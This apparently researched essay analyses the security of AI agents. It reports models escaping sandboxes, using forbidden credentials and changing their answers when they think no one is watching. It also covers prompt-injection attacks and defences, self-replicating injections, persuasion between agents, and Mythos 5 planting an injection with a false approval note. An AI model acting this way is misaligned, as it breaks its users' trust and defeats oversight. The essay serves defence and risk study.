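Anthropic recreated the main features of its incidents in simulated tests and ran several models through them. Later figures come from a separate test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, which Help Net Security described in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| Model | Severely harmful action in a simulated hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape in ordinary technical work | Used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox |
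|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | no figure |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | no figure |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | no figure |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | no figure | no figure | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | no figure | no figure | 3.1% |

Mythos 5 did badly in all three tests, and its successors did much better. This is partly because Anthropic released a version of Mythos 5 trained without exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. That version also learned from rewards that discouraged unnecessary questions. Anthropic had trained another version with the exercises, but employees found the one without them much more usable, and the safety tests showed only a small difference between the two. The company now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. Developers can evidently reduce this behaviour, but they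 may be tempted not to, because customers like an agent that doesn't give up or keep asking questions.

The percentages don't measure how often agents misbehave in everyday use. In the hacking exercise, another AI system was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often deployed agents meet similar conditions. The number of breaches depends as much on that frequency as on the percentages. Suppose, for illustration, that in one office task in a thousand an agent gets stuck and has a forbidden credential within reach, and that it uses the credential in 3% of those cases. A company that gives its agents 10,000 tasks a day would then have about two breaches a week. If the situation arose in one task in a million, the company would have about one breach every nine years.

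Good behaviour in one test also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another. Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 performed about equally in the hacking exercise, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox in 70% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. If results in one simulated test predict results in another this poorly, a company should be cautious about using either to predict what an agent will do with its real mail and files.

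### When a model suspects a test

Models also often suspect that they are being tested, which makes their behavior harder to interpret. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the model believed some part of the situation was fake in every run with a severely harmful action. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the whole environment was a simulation. Some of their harmful actions may therefore result from the test setting, and the models might behave better with real systems.

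The error can also go the other way, because a model that suspects an examiner is watching may behave better than it would in ordinary work. After the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that its actions might have done harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This is evidence that Mythos 5 can change what it writes depending on who it expects to read it, but not that it would act differently when unobserved.

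This makes the low figure for Mythos 5.2 harder to interpret. The model voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

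An agent that sincerely believes it is in a simulation can still do harm outside a test, because it may be wrong. Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, which it thought must be staged. Ordinary companies also have many things that look staged, such as sample customers, test accounts and half-finished databases, so an agent could mistake a live system for a test and do damage without intending to break a rule.

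Anthropic's pre-release tests of Mythos 5 did not reveal misalignment this severe. None of them had combined mixed signals about whether a target was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such a test and says other gaps probably remain.

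## Whether models can be trained to ignore hostile instructions

Willison changed his mind in November, after a year in which developers reported that prompt injection was working much less often. Developers argue that training, filters and constant testing can make hijacking rare, even though a language model still receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Their published results support much of this argument, but a model that resists nearly every attack in one test can follow most of the hostile instructions in another.

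### How developers make a model harder to hijack

In adversarial training, developers plant hostile instructions in the emails, web pages and files of practice tasks, and reward the model for completing the user's task without obeying those instructions. They then test the model with new attacks, many of them automated. Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan, keeps altering its hostile text and learns which changes work.

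Training changes how a model tends to respond to hostile text but doesn't stop the text from reaching it. Filters add a separate check. In many of Anthropic's products, a filter inspects tool output and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. Claude Code's auto mode adds a second filter, which checks the actions the model requests. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft also uses spotlighting, a technique that sets untrusted text apart from the rest of the input.

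Anthropic argues that an attack on auto mode has to defeat both its filters independently. If each filter missed 10% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But if both filters missed the same well-disguised attacks, up to 10% would get through.

### The 2026 results

The most detailed figures come from the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and the safety tests it ran. In the table, an attempt succeeds if the agent follows the planted instruction, and a scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt in it succeeds.

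| Test of Fable 5.1 | Could the attacker adapt? | Attempts allowed | Success without injection filters | Success with injection filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, tool use and operating a computer screen, 37 scenarios | No, fixed attacks from public contests | 1 | 0.1% | no figure |
| The same scenarios | No | 15 | 1.0% | no figure |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Yes, Shade had trained on these scenarios against earlier Claude models | 200 per scenario | 9.3% of attempts, 31 scenarios broken | 2.1% of attempts, 18 scenarios broken |
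| Coding, the same 40 scenarios | Yes, a stronger Shade with longer training | 200 per scenario | 57% of attempts, 38 scenarios broken | 13% of attempts, 36 scenarios broken |
| Operating a computer screen, 14 scenarios | Yes, Shade | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios broken | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios broken |
| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | No, attacks developed against an older Claude model | 10 per scenario | 2.6% of attempts, 10 scenarios broken | None, with auto mode |

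The fixed attacks in the first two rows had worked on several models in Gray Swan's contests. Only five succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 7,124 runs. With 15 attempts allowed, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most other models. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Gray Swan ran the Claude models with Anthropic's standard safety filters but not its prompt-injection filters, while the rival services may have had extra safeguards.

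In the browsing test with auto mode, all 1,100 attack attempts failed, ten in each of 110 scenarios. Attempts at the same scenario have much in common, so we count each scenario once. At 95% confidence, zero successes in 110 scenarios is compatible with an attacker breaking up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.3%.

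The coding results are much worse because Anthropic's system passes any request flagged by its anti-hacking filter to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Against the stronger Shade, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. This suggests that the newer model is very resistant, though the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking. It makes no difference to a user which model followed the attacker's instructions, so the higher rate is the relevant one.

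Anthropic calls the stronger Shade a stress test, because real attackers rarely know the exact task and risk being detected if they keep trying. This reasoning is fair for an attack on one company's private system, but weaker for a popular product, where an attacker can buy a subscription and practise on the same model and filters that the victim uses.

There are fewer figures for OpenAI and Google. Willison notes that OpenAI's June card for GPT-5.6 has only a short section on the subject, and VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 broke down attack success rates by setting, while other developers' cards did not. The breakdown matters because success rates can vary widely between settings, as the table shows. Google's 9.2% rate above comes from a test with fixed attacks, so an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often.

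### Results that age quickly

A good score can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. In July, 2.0% of attacks on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September, Anthropic had added 670 new attacks from Gray Swan's contests and nine more scenarios to the results it reports, and the same model's figure had risen to 4.8%. Anthropic also changed how the test handled blocked requests, so the new attacks may not account for the whole rise.

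Newer models aren't always harder to hijack. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, followed hostile instructions from the original Shade in only 0.3% of coding attempts, far fewer than Fable 5.1. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable setbacks. The CAISS researchers criticized Anthropic for disclosing the decline quietly beneath a reassuring headline.

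Fable 5.1 improved on its predecessor in all of Anthropic's prompt injection tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and tested it for prompt injection too.

### Better than a tired person, and hard to fool by email

Supporters of auto mode have some good evidence that it beats the usual alternative, a person who approves each action. Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and included a clearly dangerous command among the permission requests in each session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Willison reports that auto mode would have blocked 89% of the same actions. The experiment tested whether people notice a dangerous command, so it provides little evidence about subtler attacks, but it weakens the criticism that Anthropic loosened a safeguard by making auto mode the default.

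Anthropic also hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test the July versions of its coding agent in 72 prompt injection scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. An Anthropic employee suggested on Twitter that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

A public challenge gave a similar result for an email assistant. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from an OpenClaw assistant by sending it messages. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which was already an old model when Willison described the challenge in June. It had a few lines of instructions not to reveal secrets or run commands in response to an email.

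If those attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the success rate would be below about 0.05%. But many participants were probably amateurs, and the attackers to worry about are more skilled than the average volunteer. Willison was impressed but still advised against letting an agent do anything irreversible if prompt injection could trigger it.

### What happens when attackers adapt

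*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by fourteen researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers let attackers study each defence and revise their attacks, success rates rose above 90% against most of them, according to Willison (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*.

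The researchers used three kinds of automated attack. One used measurements from inside the model to choose better wording. Another learned by trial and error over 32 sessions of five rounds each, and a third had a language model propose attacks and improve the most promising. The researchers also ran an online contest with a $20,000 prize fund, in which 500 participants collectively defeated all twelve defences.

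These defences are older than the models in the table, so the 90% figure is out of date. But the study still shows why a low score against fixed attacks is weak evidence. Anthropic cites it as a reason for testing with attackers who adapt.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that tested the models themselves. In it, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The scenarios covered online shopping, finance, programming and other work. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply to the user.

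Attacks sometimes succeeded against all 13 models. They succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate how often the agents followed hostile instructions, because an attack didn't count as a success if the agent revealed it to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those cases.

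Attackers in the contest also had the advantage of seeing the conversation and knowing which action they had to trigger, which real attackers often have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn. They didn't study attackers who could respond to what the agent did and try again within the same conversation.

Of the attacks that broke Opus 4.5, the strongest model, between 44% and 81% also worked on each of the other models. One person wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that pretended the agent was inside a simulation. These worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This supports the pessimists' worry that one skilled attacker could reach many products, but developers have since received the contest data, and newer Claude models have done far better against these attacks.

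In August 2026 Rehberger found a way around auto mode that did not depend on planted instructions. He hid a harmful file in an archive that Claude Code downloaded and unpacked, and the agent ran the file by accident during a routine task. He reported that this worked 80% of the time. In a few runs Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

Willison accepted a reader's objection that this wasn't classic prompt injection, because the agent never mistook a hostile instruction for one from its user. Training models to ignore hostile instructions therefore has limits, since even a model that ignored every one could be wrong about what a file contains.

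### One in a thousand, a thousand times

The formula for a company with many agents also applies to an attacker who makes many attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.1%, roughly the rate at which the fixed attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, the chance is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000.

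An attacker can spread the attempts across many agents. If they send one hostile email to 1,000 mailboxes, each with an assistant that reads it, they make 1,000 attempts in a few seconds.

But real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. In an earlier version of the Gray Swan test, a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 38% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 99% chance within 100. The measured success rates were 33.6% and 63%.

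Repeated attacks succeed less often than the average success rate would predict, probably mainly because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If half of all agents were immune to a certain kind of attack and the other half obeyed it 0.2% of the time, the average would be 0.1%. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts on one randomly chosen agent would have about a 43% chance of success, rather than the 63% expected if every agent obeyed 0.1% of the time, because half the time the chosen agent would be immune. Fable 5.1's coding results show the same pattern. If the attacks' 9.3% success rate had been the same in all 40 scenarios, 200 attempts on each would almost certainly have broken every one, but nine were never broken.

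An attacker's learning has the opposite effect, because it raises the probability of success with each attempt. In the large contest, finding an attack that worked on Opus 4.5 took about 200 attempts on average. When the researchers reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models they had worked on, at least half worked again. An attacker who practises on a private copy of the product can therefore fail hundreds of times out of the victim's sight and send only the message that worked, which is far more likely to succeed than the 0.5% estimate implies.

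Defenders can also limit the number of attempts. Google suspended the account in Irarrázaval's challenge because it was receiving too many emails. Such a limit helps against an attacker who sends thousands of messages to one mailbox, but less if each message goes to a different mailbox.

When many people use the same assistant, the size of an incident depends on how similarly the copies respond to an attack. Suppose an attacker sends a message to 1,000 assistants, with a 0.1% chance of hijacking each one. If their responses are independent, the message hijacks one assistant on average. It has a 63% chance of hijacking at least one and almost no chance of hijacking a hundred. If the assistants are so alike that a message works on all of them or none, each new message has a 0.1% chance of hijacking all 1,000 and otherwise hijacks none. The average is still one assistant per message, and the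 chance of hijacking any is lower, but a large-scale incident is much more likely.

### Whether anyone expects a complete solution

In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted that December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. David C at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre holds the same view.

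Some people at Anthropic became much more confident in 2026. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said in the summer that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Anthropic was more cautious in its September card, where it called preventing prompt injection one of its highest priorities and said it still had to improve how its filters interact. When Willison discussed the 720 failed attempts in August, he said he would love to believe the problem was solved for Claude Code users but wanted more independent confirmation.

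Part of the disagreement is about whether "solved" means that ordinary attacks on a well-defended product nearly always fail, or that no text can hijack the agent. Anthropic has strong evidence of the first for browsing and for operating a computer screen, and weaker evidence for coding. Even thousands of failed attacks cannot establish the second, because an attack that nobody has tried may still work.

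For this reason, many specialists want to combine resistant models with safeguards that don't depend on the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan and several universities, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security rules outside it. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI similarly advised developers in March 2026 to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, noting that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on people.

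### The value of a low success rate

Lowering the success rate of attacks prevents a lot of harm even if some still work. If attackers send the same number of hostile messages, cutting the success rate from 5% to 0.1% prevents 98% of the hijackings. A lower rate may also discourage criminals, who have to spend longer looking for an attack that works and may find it easier to steal a password.

How much risk remains depends on what the agent can do. Suppose two agents each face 100 independent attacks a year, and each attack has a 0.1% chance of success. The first is a purchasing assistant that could lose at most $5,000 in a hijacking. Its expected loss is about $500 a year, which most firms would accept in return for the work it saves. The second can move $1 billion without anyone's approval. It has the same chance of being hijacked, about 10% a year, but its expected loss is about $95 million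 a year. One successful attack on it would meet the threshold for a large-scale incident.

Better training could reduce the second agent's risk tenfold and still leave about a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion. Its owner couldn't be sure the chance was that low, because the estimate would come from tests whose attackers may be less skilled or patient than a real one.

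## Whether one failure would spread to many agents

Few companies would let an agent move $1 billion on its own, so most large-scale incidents would have to involve many agents that each lose far less. In a correlated failure, many agents fail together because they share a model, a supplier, a tool or a weakness. Failure can also spread when one hijacked agent hijacks others, which then hijack more. The Drift theft reached over 700 organisations because they had all given access tokens to the same supplier, and no agent affected another. Researchers have made attacks spread from agent to agent in experiments since 2024, but nobody has publicly confirmed a case in ordinary use.

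### Losses that don't average out

A company with a thousand agents might hope that their failures average out, as fires do for an insurer that covers houses in a thousand different towns. Suppose each of *K* agents has a yearly loss with variance σ² (the usual measure of how widely a quantity varies), and the losses of any two agents have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average loss is then

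σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*K*].

This is because the variance of the total is the sum of *K* terms of σ², one for each agent, and *K*(*K* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *K*² gives the formula. As the number of agents grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but the first does not change.

For 1,000 agents, the variance is 0.001σ² if ρ = 0 and about 0.2σ² if ρ = 0.2, roughly 200 times as much. With 10,000 agents, the first figure would be ten times smaller and the second almost unchanged.

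A correlation of 0.2 between agents' failures makes it much more likely that they fail together. If each agent has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and ρ = 0.2, then once one agent has failed, the chance that a particular other agent has failed too is about 21%, compared with 1% if failures were independent.

Even so, the correlation ρ doesn't determine how bad the worst year would be. Suppose agents also fail independently, often enough to keep each one's yearly failure rate at 1%. A correlation of 0.2 could then come from an event that occurs about once in 500 years and stops every agent, or from one that occurs once in 120 years and stops about half of them.

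### One model, many customers

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply this reasoning to finance. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, though the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They argue that the financial system can normally absorb one institution's mistake because others aren't making the same mistake at the same time. Agents built on the same foundation model weaken that protection, because a bad update, or a software component that someone has tampered with, can reach all of them at once. Adding more agents then can't reduce the average loss in the worst cases below a certain level.

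The paper's numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee call fitting the model to real data the central open problem. They show what follows if agents share a serious weakness, but they don't measure how much weakness real agents share.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send customers encrypted records of a model's reasoning. In August 2026 Willison described how researchers had found that every model in a family used the same encryption key, so they could use a family's weakest model to recover the private reasoning of its strongest. The attack stopped working after the researchers reported it to the companies. One design choice had exposed whole ranges of products, but the companies could repair the weakness for everyone because they ran the models themselves.

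Agents that run the same model won't necessarily all fail together. An update that made the model careless with dates might ruin one firm's hotel bookings without affecting another firm's code. Different models can also share weaknesses. In the large hacking contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, many of the attacks that beat the strongest model also worked on models from other developers.

Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single foundation model. This would make the largest failures smaller, but it could make large failures more frequent. Suppose 1,000 firms each run an agent, and each supplier has an independent 1% chance per year of a fault that stops all its customers' agents. If the firms were spread evenly across more suppliers, each fault would stop fewer agents, but the chance of at least one fault in a given year would be higher.

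| Where the firms get their agents | Firms stopped in an average year | Variance of the average loss | Chance in a year of a fault that stops at least 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 10 | σ² | 1% |
| Ten unrelated suppliers, 100 firms each | 10 | 0.1σ² | about 9.6% |
| A separate supplier for each firm | 10 | 0.001σ² | 0%, since each fault stops one firm |

If a large-scale incident is one that disrupts at least 100 organisations, moving 1,000 firms from one supplier to ten makes such an incident nearly ten times as likely, but each incident stops 100 firms instead of all 1,000. The change could still be worthwhile. If the firms were hospitals, patients could go elsewhere when a tenth of them had trouble, but not when all of them did.

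Variety also has a drawback when some suppliers' models are easier to hijack than others. In Anthropic's September tests with fixed attacks, hostile text worked about nine times as often on the best model from another developer as on Fable 5.1. A firm that switched models for variety might lower the correlation between failures but have its agents hijacked more often.

Concentration is more dangerous when there are attackers than when failures are only accidental. If attackers gain more when more agents share a weakness, but the weakness is no harder to find, a popular model becomes a better target as more companies adopt it. Nagaraj and Lee add that companies will spend too little on prevention, because part of the benefit goes to other companies that an attack would otherwise have reached. They also argue that monitoring can't lower the floor when the harm is irreversible, but this depends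 on their assumption that no review can intercept the irreversible action. That assumption would be false for a payment that waits for somebody's approval.

### When an outbreak grows

A compromise spreads from agent to agent by the same arithmetic as an epidemic. *R* is the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises. If *R* is below 1, each round of compromises tends to be smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. The outbreak can keep growing if *R* is above 1, until no new agents are left to reach.

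Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hijacked assistant writes to 20 other assistants and each message has a 10% chance of hijacking its reader. *R* is then 2, and after ten rounds one hijacked assistant has led to about 2,000 on average. If a filter cuts the chance to 4%, *R* falls to 0.8 and the outbreak ends after reaching about five assistants on average, including the first. The same filter would still be poor protection for a single mailbox against a determined attacker.

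Even when *R* is below 1, the damage can be large if the attacker starts with many agents. The average final total is the starting number divided by (1 − *R*), so an attacker who directly hijacks 100 assistants would end up with about 500 when *R* is 0.8. An outbreak that starts small can also die out by chance. Even with *R* at 2, one that begins with a single assistant has about an 18% chance of dying out.

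Using the average number of contacts can also underestimate *R* when a few agents have far more contacts than the rest. Suppose nine assistants in ten have 10 contacts each and the tenth has 110, which still averages 20. The assistants with 110 contacts are eleven times as likely to receive the hostile message as the others, so the average victim would have 65 contacts, and *R* would be about 2.6 even at a 4% chance per message. Protecting the best-connected agents, or using network segmentation to limit whom they can reach, would therefore reduce *R* more than protecting the same number of ordinary ones.

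The success rates that developers publish are averages over many different attacks, but a self-spreading attack sends much the same text to every agent, so the published rates don't quite fit this calculation. If a message that had already hijacked one agent worked on half of the others that shared its model, *R* would rise above 1 once each hijacked agent contacted three of them. Mixing models helps, provided the same text doesn't work on all of them.

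Whether an attack spreads also depends on how many people have assistants. Suppose a hijacked assistant writes to 50 people and its message hijacks 5% of the assistants that read it. If a fifth of people have assistants, *R* is 0.5, and if three-fifths do, it is 1.5. For years the same attack would die out each time, then it would begin to spread once adoption passed 40%, even if neither the attack nor the models had changed. This is why the attackers in Miessler's scenario wait for adoption to grow.

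### Instructions that copy themselves

A self-replicating prompt injection is hostile text that makes an agent do what the attacker wants and pass the text on. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrated one against email assistants that store incoming messages and look them up when drafting new ones. The researchers called it Morris-II, after the Morris worm that spread across the internet in 1988.

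*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the updated results. The test used 2,000 publicly available emails from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five messages from a compromised assistant compromised another assistant, so the number of compromised assistants would have grown if each sent more than five messages. In a run through 20 assistants, one after another, the malicious text almost always copied itself and did its damage with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while its success rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

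A later demonstration, Prompt Infection, passed hostile instructions directly between cooperating models. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), which recounts both studies, found that reading can be more dangerous than writing in systems built around language models. An agent that only opens a file may still follow instructions in it. This reverses a common assumption in computer security, where the main worry is usually who can change a file.

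These early tests used models that are now old, but newer ones have also copied hostile text. In June 2026, while training GPT-5.6 to resist attacks, OpenAI gave its automated attacker, GPT-Red, the extra goal of making the target model repeat each injection where others could read it. OpenAI published the results on 25 September.

*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes attacks that spread through email, files, code comments and the messaging service Slack. In the simplest example, an agent answering an email copied the whole hostile message into its reply. In others, an agent deleted a folder of reports or removed a security check from a program before passing the attack on. The email and file attacks worked on research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, while the Slack attack worked on the larger GPT-5.5.

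All of this happened in simulation, and OpenAI's examples show one agent copying the text but don't show it spreading from agent to agent. Copying is one condition for an outbreak, but *R* is still unknown. A second agent would also have to read the copy, obey it and write to others, and the text would have to get past any filters along the way.

OpenAI said it had seen no sign of such attacks in real security incidents or anywhere else outside its training environments, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). The company has added self-copying to the goals that GPT-Red pursues in training, so future models will be exposed to such attacks before release. That should lower the chance that each message succeeds, and therefore lower *R*.

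In July 2026, Willison reported a demonstration that was closer to ordinary office work. The researcher Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document that someone might use as source material in Copilot for Word. Copilot could follow the instructions, alter the document it was helping to write, and copy the hidden text into it. If a colleague later used the new document as a source, the attack could spread again without the original file. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before publication, but still had none that covered every version of the attack.

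This attack spreads from one document to another only when somebody uses an infected document with Copilot, so it would probably spread more slowly than an attack that sends its own email. But a much-used contract template could be the source for hundreds of documents, which would make it equivalent to an assistant with 110 contacts.

### Agents that persuade each other

Hostile text can also spread by persuading agents. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) defines mind viruses as ideas or goals that lead an agent to pass them on to other agents. In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared programming project for 30 turns each. The researchers gave one agent a cause to promote, such as the welfare of whales or the dominance of AI over humans, and allowed it only to message the others. An AI judge read each agent's memory file and counted the agent as infected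 only if the file clearly argued for the cause.

Persuasive wording was hard to guess, so the researchers had a model write variations of the starting instructions, kept those that spread best, and repeated this over several generations.

Harmless causes generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The message about AI dominance persuaded Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but failed with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. In the Gemini teams, converted agents abandoned their work, wrote scripts to keep the message alive, and often discussed converting or "purging" agents that hadn't joined. Seriously harmful actions were rare, but in one of 20 trials, agents ran commands to probe the cloud system that hosted their sandbox.

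Much of this success came from one agent that kept messaging all the others. When that agent could reach only one colleague, who then had to persuade the rest, far fewer agents adopted the cause. A worm spreads only if the agents it persuades go on to persuade others, so the high infection rates in the fully connected teams overstate how well the messages would spread through a larger network.

Papadopoulos and colleagues then tested longer chains, using agents modelled on OpenClaw that met in pairs, exchanged messages, and then lost their memory of the conversation but kept their files. The researchers selected messages for this setting and produced some that passed through ten meetings with their meaning mostly intact. Others kept spreading but gradually lost their meaning, which would make them of little use to whoever wrote them. For example, a message about American dominance became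 a note on how much the agents depended on the Linux operating system. Selection favoured messages that contained instructions to copy them word for word, which makes a mind virus similar to a self-replicating prompt injection.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to the agents' standing instructions, made them almost completely immune. This defence takes unusually little effort. Agents that already had a task were also harder to convert than idle ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. Relying on the warning alone would be unwise, because an attacker could select messages that work on agents that have it, just as the researchers selected theirs.

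### Worms that bring their own model

A different kind of AI worm spreads between computers without needing to mislead anyone's agent. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, June 2026) reports on a prototype that learns as it spreads. Its makers hope it will help the world prepare for malicious software that uses AI.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from Palisade Research, shows that a model can spread by copying itself to other servers. Three Qwen models that anyone can download each broke into a vulnerable server and copied themselves onto it, along with the software they needed to run. Their copies then did the same to new servers, and one chain ran for three hops. Stopping such an attack means disabling every copy, since the copies don't depend on a central machine.

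Having to copy a whole model makes spreading harder, however. The smallest of the three has 27 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, and at two bytes each they fill about 54 gigabytes. Each new victim must have both an exploitable weakness and enough computing power to run the copy, so an ordinary office laptop would be a poor host. This limits how many machines the model can spread to, at least until smaller models can do the same work.

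An outbreak of this kind of worm would be a conventional cyberattack, however large it grew. The worm could attack a company that has no agents, so training AI office assistants to ignore hostile text would not stop it. Installing security updates quickly would help, as it does against older worms.

### Cascades outside the experiments

Agents have already drawn other agents into harmful behaviour without an attacker. In the OpenAI incident that METR investigated, earlier agents left instructions on the shared message board, so those that joined late didn't have to work out how to get out or whom to attack.

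One agent has also tried to hijack other people's agents. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test in July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. It hid a prompt injection for coding agents in a bug report and left a false message telling the next AI agent that the change had been approved, according to the institute's report, which Willison summarised. The institute said the attempts failed and that it knew of no resulting harm. The injection wasn't designed to copy itself, but the model targeted other agents without being told to, so a future outbreak might not need a person to write the attack.

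Ordinary trust between agents could spread mistakes too. Suppose a purchasing agent wrongly approves a supplier, and other agents treat that approval as a check they needn't repeat. Nagaraj and Lee call the resulting amplification a social multiplier. In its simplest form, each agent's error rate is its own rate *a* plus a fraction *d* of the group's average rate *h*, so *h* = *a* + *dh*, which gives *h* = *a*/(1 − *d*). If *a* is 1%, the group's rate is 2% when *d* is 0.5 and 10% when *d* is 0.9. Nagaraj and Lee warn that if agents defer to each other more when conditions are bad, they can start failing together even though nothing has gone wrong with the model they share.

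As of early December 2026, no public account confirms that a self-replicating prompt injection has spread among deployed agents. The lack of known cases is better evidence here than it is for EchoLeak, because an email worm that reached thousands of mailboxes would leave thousands of copies of its text. A worm that spread slowly through Word documents could go unnoticed for much longer.

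## Designs that limit what a compromised agent can reach

Training, filters and a mix of models make it less likely that a hostile message will hijack an agent or spread to the next one. Containment starts from the assumption that some message will work anyway, or that the agent will overstep its limits unprompted. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes containment in terms of what the affected program can still reach, including tools, data and credentials.

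These limits work regardless of what caused the bad action. A mail server that never lets an assistant delete anything protects the manager's mail from deletion by a hijacker, by a thief with the assistant's login or by the assistant's own mistake. Containment would still be useful even if developers solved prompt injection. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), recommends controls that "remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned".

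The guide also suggests judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", meaning the worst thing it can do before it needs another independent decision. For an agent that can move $1 billion without approval, that is a $1 billion loss, even if attackers rarely fool the model.

### One hostile message and no controls

The example of the purchasing manager's email assistant shows what each control achieves. Suppose attackers have taken over the packaging supplier's email account and send the manager a price list with hidden instructions, which the model obeys. The instructions tell any assistant to collect the firm's contracts and its other suppliers' prices, send them outside the firm, and delete the message.

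With no controls, the assistant runs on the manager's laptop and logs in as the manager with a token that never expires. It can read 20,000 messages, 3,000 shared files and the passwords saved on the laptop (the numbers are invented). It can send any of this to anyone, forward the hostile message to the whole address book, and delete or overwrite anything the manager could.

### Credentials for one task

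Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. This is hard to arrange in advance because the tasks keep changing. An assistant that copies prices in the morning may have to book travel in the afternoon, so whoever sets it up tends to grant all the access it might need.

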